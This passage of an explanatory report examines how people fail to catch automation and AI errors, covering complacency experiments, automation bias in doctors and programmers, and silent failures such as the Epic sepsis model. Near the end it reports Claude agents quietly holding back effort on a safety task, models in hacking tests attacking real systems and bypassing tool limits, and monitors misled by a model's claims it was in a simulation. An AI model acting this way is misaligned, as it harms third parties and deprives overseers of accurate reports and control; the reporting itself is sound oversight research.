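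People who repeatedly answer "no" also sometimes fall into a rhythm and answer before they have finished looking. Screeners, radiologists and claims reviewers all do such repetitive work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many attempts to reduce the effect have failed, although airports try to keep screeners alert by adding fictitious weapons to their X-ray images.

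The low-prevalence effect and complacency can easily occur together. The motor adjuster who reread no files in the week before Christmas checked too little. Even if the adjuster had reread all forty and one had contained a swapped date, they might have looked straight at the date and approved the file.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) thought that researchers and accident investigators were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time. Suppose a fault lasts ten seconds, as it did in the flight simulation, and the best way to balance the gauges against the joystick and fuel tasks is to glance at the gauges every twenty seconds. A person who does this will miss about half the faults despite monitoring optimally. A missed fault is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often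 than was optimal.

Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes a complaint that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be responsible. The article also shows how freely investigators use the word. Britain's rail accident investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, a team had walked back from a work site without harm while trains were running, and did the same after lunch. The team agreed that they had been complacent. But one safe walk is some evidence, though not much, that a route is safe, and a manager can't tell from the label how much weight the team should have given it.

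The gauge experiments are partly open to this objection because they mainly measured how many failures people caught, which doesn't show how often people looked. But comparing the groups partly answers it. The changeable computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, the same as the average for the two steady versions combined. The groups had the same tasks and instructions, but the group with the changeable computer caught far more failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups did the manual tasks, so the steady group could apparently have caught more with little harm to their other work, although a study this small might not detect a modest decline.

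*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should increase as people see the automation work well. The paper treats this as inconsistent with the usual explanation.

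Moray and Inagaki were right about what counts as proof, and the definition of complacency already includes their condition in the word "warrants". The attentional account also removes much of the blame from the people monitoring, because it attributes their misses to competing work. Steady automation probably still makes people check too little, but the detection rates alone don't establish by how much.

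To test fairly for complacency, researchers have to record where and how often people look, using an eye tracker for gauges or a log of opened files for insurance claims. They then have to compare this with how often people should have looked, given how common faults are, how much harm a missed one does and how much checking disrupts other work. That disruption can be large. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Researchers also have to separate faults that nobody looked at from faults that somebody looked at but didn't recognize, or they will mistake the low-prevalence effect for complacency.

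In an office, the optimal amount of checking also depends on whose interests are counted. If the motor adjuster's bonus depends on closing claims, rereading no files in December was reasonable for the adjuster but bad for the insurer. An eye tracker could not determine whose interests should set the standard. Whoever sets the caseload in effect decides how much checking the insurer gets.

### From gauges to claim files

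Participants in the 1992 experiment had ten minutes of practice and spent two hours in total with a computer that missed at least one malfunction in eight. The insurer's adjusters spend months with a model that is usually right. Working longer with a more reliable system could make people check even less. But adjusters might also learn over those months where the model is weak, which participants had little chance to do in two hours.

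The faults were also clear-cut. A pointer was either in its normal range or out of it, and it went back at once when a person pressed the right key. Another experiment in the same report used subtler deviations. The computer took over one of the three tasks and occasionally did it slightly badly, for example by letting the target drift slowly or switching off a pump late. Afterward, people reported 50% of the deviations in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. Only six people did each task, and the researchers deliberately avoided asking about deviations after every block, so some people may have noticed one and forgotten it. Even these subtler deviations appeared on the screen in front of them.

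A swapped date stays the same however long the adjuster studies the file, so they will find the error only by comparing the date with the original repair bill. The model also attaches a well-written note explaining why the claim looks suspicious, which gives the adjuster a reason to believe it, whereas the gauges in these experiments came with no explanation.

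## Experiments on people who check today's AI systems

In several recent experiments, researchers planted faults in an AI system's work or advice and recorded who found them. Some of the faults were as easy to overlook as the swapped repair date.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) analyzed the work of 36 people who could program in Python, most of whom rated themselves intermediate. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible fault and one with a silent fault. Participants had to run automated checks before handing over their work. The program with the visible fault failed these checks, with a comment explaining the problem, but the one with the silent fault passed. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

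One task was to total what each club member owed. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested it with a canceled charge would have seen nothing wrong, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the program would have shown the full charge as owed when the balance should be zero.

In the first round, participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks. The researchers then showed them how their three programs had done, and participants fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. Their checks were better targeted this time, but no more frequent. One participant said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions."

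Few offices tell people which of their last three approvals were wrong, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, though only a rough one. Four of every participant's six tasks contained a fault, which should have made people more suspicious than most employees are. But they may also have been less careful because, as one participant said, nothing bad would happen if they missed a fault.

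The overall figure of 39% also depends heavily on which six faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that treated back-to-back classes as overlapping and merged them.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-fault tasks with a recorded outcome.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
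|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the minimum. The largest group reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. They were already checking the agent's work, so a manager who told them to check it would have asked for nothing new. At the insurer, the equivalent would be an adjuster who doubts a fraud referral and asks the model whether it is sure.

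The table also separates faults that nobody exposed from faults that somebody had in front of them but didn't recognize. The gauge experiments could not make this distinction. Only five failures came from misread evidence. In most of the others, the participant never ran the test that would have shown the problem, whereas in the luggage searches the missed target was in the picture.

People who knew the work better fixed more of the silent faults. Self-described beginners fixed about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in insurance, using the model every day for a year would not by itself make an adjuster a better judge of its decisions.

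### Confidence, keystrokes and time

After each task, participants rated from one to five how confident they were that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures they gave a four or a five. Average confidence on silent-fault tasks barely changed after participants had seen their results, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

Activity was no better as a sign of good checking. Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish the tasks in which people fixed the fault from those in which they missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses that tracked participants' gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing gave no reliable sign either.

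Time looks more promising, because people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-fault tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. But some of the extra five minutes presumably went to repairing the faults they found. If an insurer required at least ten minutes for each file, its reviewers might take longer to approve files without catching more faults.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked did carry some information. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was useless, because some people just give higher marks. Participants also gave these ratings after the task, when finding a fault may have made them feel thorough. Still, when an adjuster says they rushed today's files, the claims manager should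 probably believe it.

This is awkward for organizations that document their oversight. A log can show that an adjuster opened the file, scrolled to the end and clicked "approve", and the adjuster can sincerely sign a statement of confidence, but people who missed the fault in this experiment could have supplied both.

### After a visible failure

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. In the main experiment, the team could see how long such a reminder lasts.

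Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Complacency theory would predict such a drop, since each success makes checking seem less necessary, but it is surprising to see it after a single success.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive, which seems right. Overall, participants were about as good at fixing silent faults after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). An embarrassing public error might make the insurer's staff more careful for a while, but the claims manager should not count on that lasting.

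### Doctors who followed wrong advice

The programmers received finished work. In most of the medical experiments, the doctor sees the evidence and the AI system's opinion of it at the same time, as the insurer's home adjusters do.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

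| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. But the right suggestions may have raised the scores in the third column, in which case the drop overstates the harm. A comparison with unaided reading would be fairer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than tools in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists of every level, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

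Sánchez also describes a study that did include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI system missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that people treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. The insurer's monitor flags only unusually large payments, and an adjuster could easily assume that an unflagged payment has been checked.

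Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. Despite their training, physicians in that group reasoned significantly less well than those given error-free advice.

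As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the course was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a general course can only teach physicians that such systems make mistakes, not whether the paragraph on the screen is wrong.

Medical knowledge may be a better defense against AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

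Those advanced residents were still in training, yet they resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. The most likely reason is that the errors were easier to spot. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the findings were written out in words, so a resident who understood them could see that the estimate was implausible. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five, while the early-stage residents' was three. Nobody has tested this explanation, and each group had only ten people.

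### Doctors who ignored right advice

People also reject advice they should take. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions.

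The management researcher Alex Moehring and colleagues ran two experiments on how people combine their own judgment with a machine's. Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about both in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. In one experiment, fact-checkers saw an AI estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even when it was 95%, and when the AI system was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. The main cause was overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information.

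The other experiment involved more than 225 radiologists and an AI tool that, on its own, outperformed about three-quarters of them. Giving them the tool did not improve their accuracy on average, because accuracy rose when the tool's predictions were confident but fell when they were uncertain. The radiologists judged their own ability fairly accurately but gave the tool too little weight. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although these were based on the same X-rays.

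A small calculation shows why that second mistake matters. Suppose that half of a batch of suspicious claims are fraudulent. An adjuster studies a photograph and puts the chance of fraud at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model also says 80%. If the model had used separate evidence, the adjuster should multiply the odds:

*4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1, which is about 94%.*

But if the model's answer is based on the same detail in the same photograph, the adjuster has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. People who count overlapping opinions as separate evidence become overconfident.

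Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. This aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. So expertise may help people reject wrong advice but also make them more likely to reject correct advice.

### When people follow and when they refuse

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments test for two different mistakes, and the same person can make both. Researchers who plant wrong advice will find people who follow it, while those who supply a machine that is better than its users will mostly find people who don't follow it enough.

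An override rate that matches the model's error rate could mislead the insurer. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and an adjuster overrides 50 of its decisions. The override rate is 5% whether the adjuster overrode the 50 wrong decisions, which leaves no errors, or 50 right ones, which leaves 100.

The evidence suggests that people tend to follow wrong advice when they can't easily judge the matter themselves, as with the early-stage residents, and to reject correct advice when they have already formed a view and trust it too much, as the fact-checkers did. Neither tendency always holds. For example, the radiologists in Moehring's experiment underused the tool without being overconfident.

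Sánchez suggests that how much work it takes to check an AI's output also matters. During a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), software can mark a possible growth, which the doctor can inspect in a moment. In one randomized trial, such software raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A complete diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because the physician has to redo most of the reasoning. This hypothesis fits the results of Goh's trial, but that trial did not test it.

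Underuse is the safer mistake for an overseer only when the machine is wrong. If the insurer's monitor correctly flags a payment and the claims manager approves it anyway, assuming another false alarm, the misbehavior continues because the manager trusted their own judgment too much.

### Does long use wear away skill?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who use an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. They approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue, and they lose the skills they would need to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could create a feedback loop by shaping later models, since developers train models on human feedback.

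The paper is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments. Its point about divided attention is well supported, including by the gauge studies, but the evidence that AI reduces professional skill is weaker.

The best-known study of deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval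 for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Total colonoscopies also rose during those months, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload might explain the result. A hurried doctor would spend less time inspecting the bowel, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

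The results with the software switched on are also puzzling, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any software. Perhaps their unaided skill had declined so much that the software could not make up for it. Or perhaps something about those three months, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

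Budzyń and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at the later period would have seen 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, and would have credited the software with an improvement. The insurer could make the same mistake if it used an outage to compare the model with adjusters sorting claims by hand, because adjusters who were out of practice would make the model look good.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9%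 to 39.5% with the software, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that last rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

The trial could have missed a modest loss, since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. It also excluded the smallest polyps. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the software caused the decline in Poland, it may therefore have been a temporary loss of attention that disappears once the software is gone.

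That would reassure a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors could manage without AI, but it would be less reassuring to the claims manager, whose adjusters have to check the model while it is running.

None of these experiments followed people for months to see whether they kept catching an AI system's mistakes. The programmers worked with their agent for a single session. The colonoscopy studies lasted much longer, but they counted the growths doctors found without recording whether anyone noticed one the software had missed. The insurer's adjusters are about to start their second year with the model, and no experiment has yet tested whether people still catch a model's mistakes after working with it that long.

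## Records of failures that stayed silent

Some people who run AI systems have published records of failures that occurred after months of use. These records can show what caused a failure, how long it lasted, what the automated checks reported in the meantime and who noticed it.

### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

The most detailed record comes from Wu, whose personal AI assistant once wrote up an error page as industry news. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac and sends Wu digests through messaging apps. By June 2026 it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its rules and settings.

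Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something was failing, or had already failed, while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu wrote an analysis of each incident with help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and grouped them by how the error had escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example | Silent for | What the indicators showed |
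|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved in an unexpected way | 1 | A badly encoded character stopped the program that watched the other programs | 7 days | Nothing, because no program watched the watcher |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter | 5 days | All tests passed, because the test files followed the same wrong assumption |
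| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An evening digest failed because daytime jobs had used up a free quota | 2 days | An alert that said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turned an error into believable content | 4 | A weekly review consisted of leftover headings | Weeks | A status file that recorded a successful run of the model |
| Somebody skipped a setup step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the problem | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed because macOS denied access | 60 days | Diagnostic tools returned empty results, which looked normal |

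The 60-day figure is a little misleading, because for much of that time Wu and Claude knew something was wrong but not why. They spent several weeks testing and rejecting six explanations for the failed backups. The Mac's security settings had blocked both the backup job and the tools they were using to investigate. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal, although an empty result can mean either that there is no problem or that the tool was blocked.

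Also, 67 of the checks weren't running, because a program looked for their code in the wrong place. Finding no code didn't cause an error, so all 67 passed for months. Wu found out only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which didn't report the fault.

In the 13-hour incident, the assistant noted in a file that it had finished a task, but the software reserved that file's name for another purpose. Any text in the file made the model answer every message with a code word meaning "nothing needs attention", and another component removed the code word before delivery. The user got no replies, although each component worked as its designer intended.

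### How an error page became news

The invented news analysis is the clearest example of an error turning into believable content. Wu traced it step by step:

1. Every night, a job asks a language model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes. A further request asks the model to combine the signals into an analysis.
2. One note contained a malformed character from a web page. It interrupted the program while it was writing a request, and the component that received the incomplete request answered "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
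3. The job printed its log messages to the same output channel as the model's answers. The next program treated everything on that channel as signals, so it saved the error messages.
4. The model then looked for a theme in the saved signals. Since they were full of error messages from a web service, it wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest.

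The most important repair was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel. Removing malformed characters would have fixed only this trigger, and the next unusual error could have reached the model by the same route. Wu found that faults came back when a repair addressed only the first symptom. For example, two days after a script that lacked a necessary line was repaired, an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others.

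Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and describes it as specific to systems built on language models. Wu's own weekly review is a counterexample, because a simple text filter produced it after the model failed to run. Still, a language model can produce a far more convincing story than a text filter can. If the insurer's scanning software returned an error message instead of a repair bill, the model might write that the customer had submitted an unreadable invoice and refer the claim to the fraud team.

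### Who noticed

A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. These discoveries began with ordinary comments, such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu began spending half an hour a week reading the assistant's output without writing any code, and kept finding problems that the automated checks had missed.

The reader in this case had also built the system, and knew what a good digest looked like and which jobs should have run. Wu acknowledges that having such an attentive operator may have raised the 70% figure, which is approximate. A customer who receives one letter from the insurer has much less to compare it with.

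The tests found almost none of these failures, but this is weak evidence about how useful the tests were, because Wu included only silent failures and one that a test caught at once would not have been silent. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit could have partly caught two of them and fully caught none. This result has the same limitation, since incidents that the audit did catch were very unlikely to enter the list.

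In 12 of the 15 incidents, no check had ever covered the kind of problem that occurred. Wu judged that the checks added afterward would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring. This is the operator's own assessment, but it is plausible because people usually write checks for problems they have already had. For example, the insurer could write a test for swapped dates in an afternoon once it had been told about the swaps.

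### Are half of all incidents silent?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, companies' own accounts, academic papers and the press. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj classifies 19 of the 36 incidents (53%) as silent.

Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer sorted 20 of them into six failure types and agreed with Bajaj on every one.

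Bajaj also uses "silent" in two senses. In one passage, it describes failures that an audit, a complaint or a manual review reveals weeks or months later. In the passage that gives the 53%, it means only that no alert went off. Bajaj seems to have used the second, looser sense when counting. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents count as silent, yet the median time to detection is 72 hours. At least seven of the 13 were therefore detected within three days. Only five of the 13 were not silent, so at least two silent failures were detected within three days.

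Five of the 19 silent incidents are evaluation failures, in which the measurements were wrong. Bajaj treats such failures as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent.

Even if these 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could be between about 37% and 68% (a 95% confidence interval). The sample isn't random, because an incident usually has to do serious harm to reach a court or a regulator. This could bias the figure in either direction. Ordinary outages set off alarms and rarely end in court, so the collection may include too few noisy failures. It also leaves out silent failures that nobody has discovered.

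Bajaj also reports that adding 14 composite incidents, based on anonymized failures at companies, barely changes the result (52%), and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But whoever composes an incident also decides whether it is silent. The paper's references also need checking, because one entry gives the identifier of Wu's study with a different title and authors.

The paper shows that many harmful failures became public even though no alarm had gone off. None of the four infrastructure failures in its collection was silent, which fits the earlier point about outages. The paper does not provide a reliable estimate of how many AI failures are silent in general.

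### The accounts that had to be right

Bajaj describes the collection as failures of language models, but one of its sources is the public inquiry into Horizon, an accounting system that contained no AI. Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software made branch accounts show money missing when none was. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters, who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. According to Bajaj, more than 700 were wrongfully prosecuted.

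Subpostmasters complained about the shortfalls from early on. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and a person running a village branch had little chance of getting any. In 2019, about 20 years after Horizon came into use, a High Court judge found, in a lawsuit brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, that the early version of the system had not been "remotely robust".

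This failure was always visible to the people it harmed, but managers took a shortfall as evidence of theft or carelessness in the branch, so complaints did not lead them to doubt the software. As Bajaj points out, the checks used the system's own output as the truth.

The insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A customer tells the fraud team that the repair took place on 4 May, after the accident. The team looks at the model's note, which says 5 April, and concludes that the customer is lying. The original repair bill would show the correct date, but until somebody opens it, an honest customer who protests will sound like a fraudster.

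### The alerts that never appeared

The Epic Sepsis Model performed badly without giving anyone a reason to complain. Epic, which sells software for patient records, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. It scores a patient's risk of sepsis, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score is high.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while flagging 18% of all hospital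 stays.

Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning the alert level could have reduced missed patients but added false alarms, or the reverse. It would not have improved the 63%, because that figure measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of where a hospital sets the alert.

Nobody can say exactly how long the problem went unnoticed, because the model didn't break at a particular moment. The study covered hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and its results were published in June 2021. Doctors could see the false alarms, but the missed patients were hard to notice because no alert appeared for them. A doctor who recognized sepsis without an alert would simply have treated it. To find the misses, researchers had to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and then check their scores.

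The insurer's wrongful payments are similar. To find them, the insurer would have to sample paid claims and investigate whether each should have been paid.

### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. Contractors from outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that read conversations and block help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that these classifiers had not been running on the contractors' conversations.

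According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so dangerous requests would have left no record for reviewers.

Because the classifiers were not working, the contractor platforms produced no warnings about biological weapons for eleven months. Working classifiers would also have produced none if nobody had asked a dangerous question. Anthropic's earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since revised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

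The Next Web does not say who discovered the gap. It reports that Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the people on these platforms had written, and that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 of the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

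This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's catch rate, because people read only 92 of the conversations. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

The *Risk Report* also describes a case in which the models' own behavior was the problem. For its safety research, Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent was uneasy, so it decided to refine known methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in a shared notebook. Other agents followed the decision.

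The automated scores continued to look normal, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure. After three days, someone noticed slow progress and read the notebook. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has some sympathy for the agents, given what Anthropic had asked of them, but agrees that quietly holding back effort could become dangerous. In this case, the agents had not hidden their decision, which was in the notebook, but the people in charge were looking at the scores.

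### An incident from January, found in August

Anthropic's other disclosure concerns tests of its models' hacking skills, for which an outside partner had built simulated targets. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and some models attacked real systems.

OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic searched about 141,000 *transcripts*, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

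That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic said in September that staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems. They included a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems in January.

These actions were not subtle. In one incident from the first search, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site where programmers get code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anyone who read that transcript would have seen a problem. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*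 (2026).

An automated reviewer might have missed the problem even after reading the transcript. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led them to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

Anthropic was also persuaded at first. In its July report, it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks, even though its investigators had the full transcripts.

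After discovering the January incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search covered a vast number of transcripts but looked for only one kind of problem. It would have missed a model that did its assigned work slightly badly without accessing the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also described milder cases, in which models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

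### Failures missing from the records

These failures are on record because somebody found, investigated and published them, so the recorded silences are shorter on average than those of all failures. Wu's assistant had been in continuous use for only about three months when the study ended, so it could not have had a silent failure lasting a year. The study also omits any failure that was still silent in June.

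The records also overrepresent failures that look odd once a person reads the output. A report of a crisis that never happened is easy to check. If the assistant had left out the most important article of the day, the digest would have seemed normal, and its owner could have noticed the omission only by learning of the article elsewhere. Researchers found the Epic model's misses only because they could compare its scores with later diagnoses. Many organizations have no equivalent record of outcomes, or have one but never compare it with the system's output.

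The number of known failures also depends on companies' willingness to publish them. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This does not show that the rivals had fewer failures, and a company with a longer list of incidents may just have looked harder for them.

The frequencies Wu reports are unlikely to apply elsewhere, because Wu studied one assistant with one owner on one computer, and some of its faults depended on peculiarities of macOS. Wu expects the mechanisms to recur in other systems but doesn't claim that the percentages will. The break-ins occurred during tests in which people had told the models to hack something, an instruction that an insurer would not give its claims model.

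In the model's first year, staff recorded two outages and a batch of payments sent twice in the insurer's own incident log. The log has no entries about dates, and the claims manager has been citing their absence as evidence that the model reads dates correctly.

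## Measuring whether a deployed model's behavior changes

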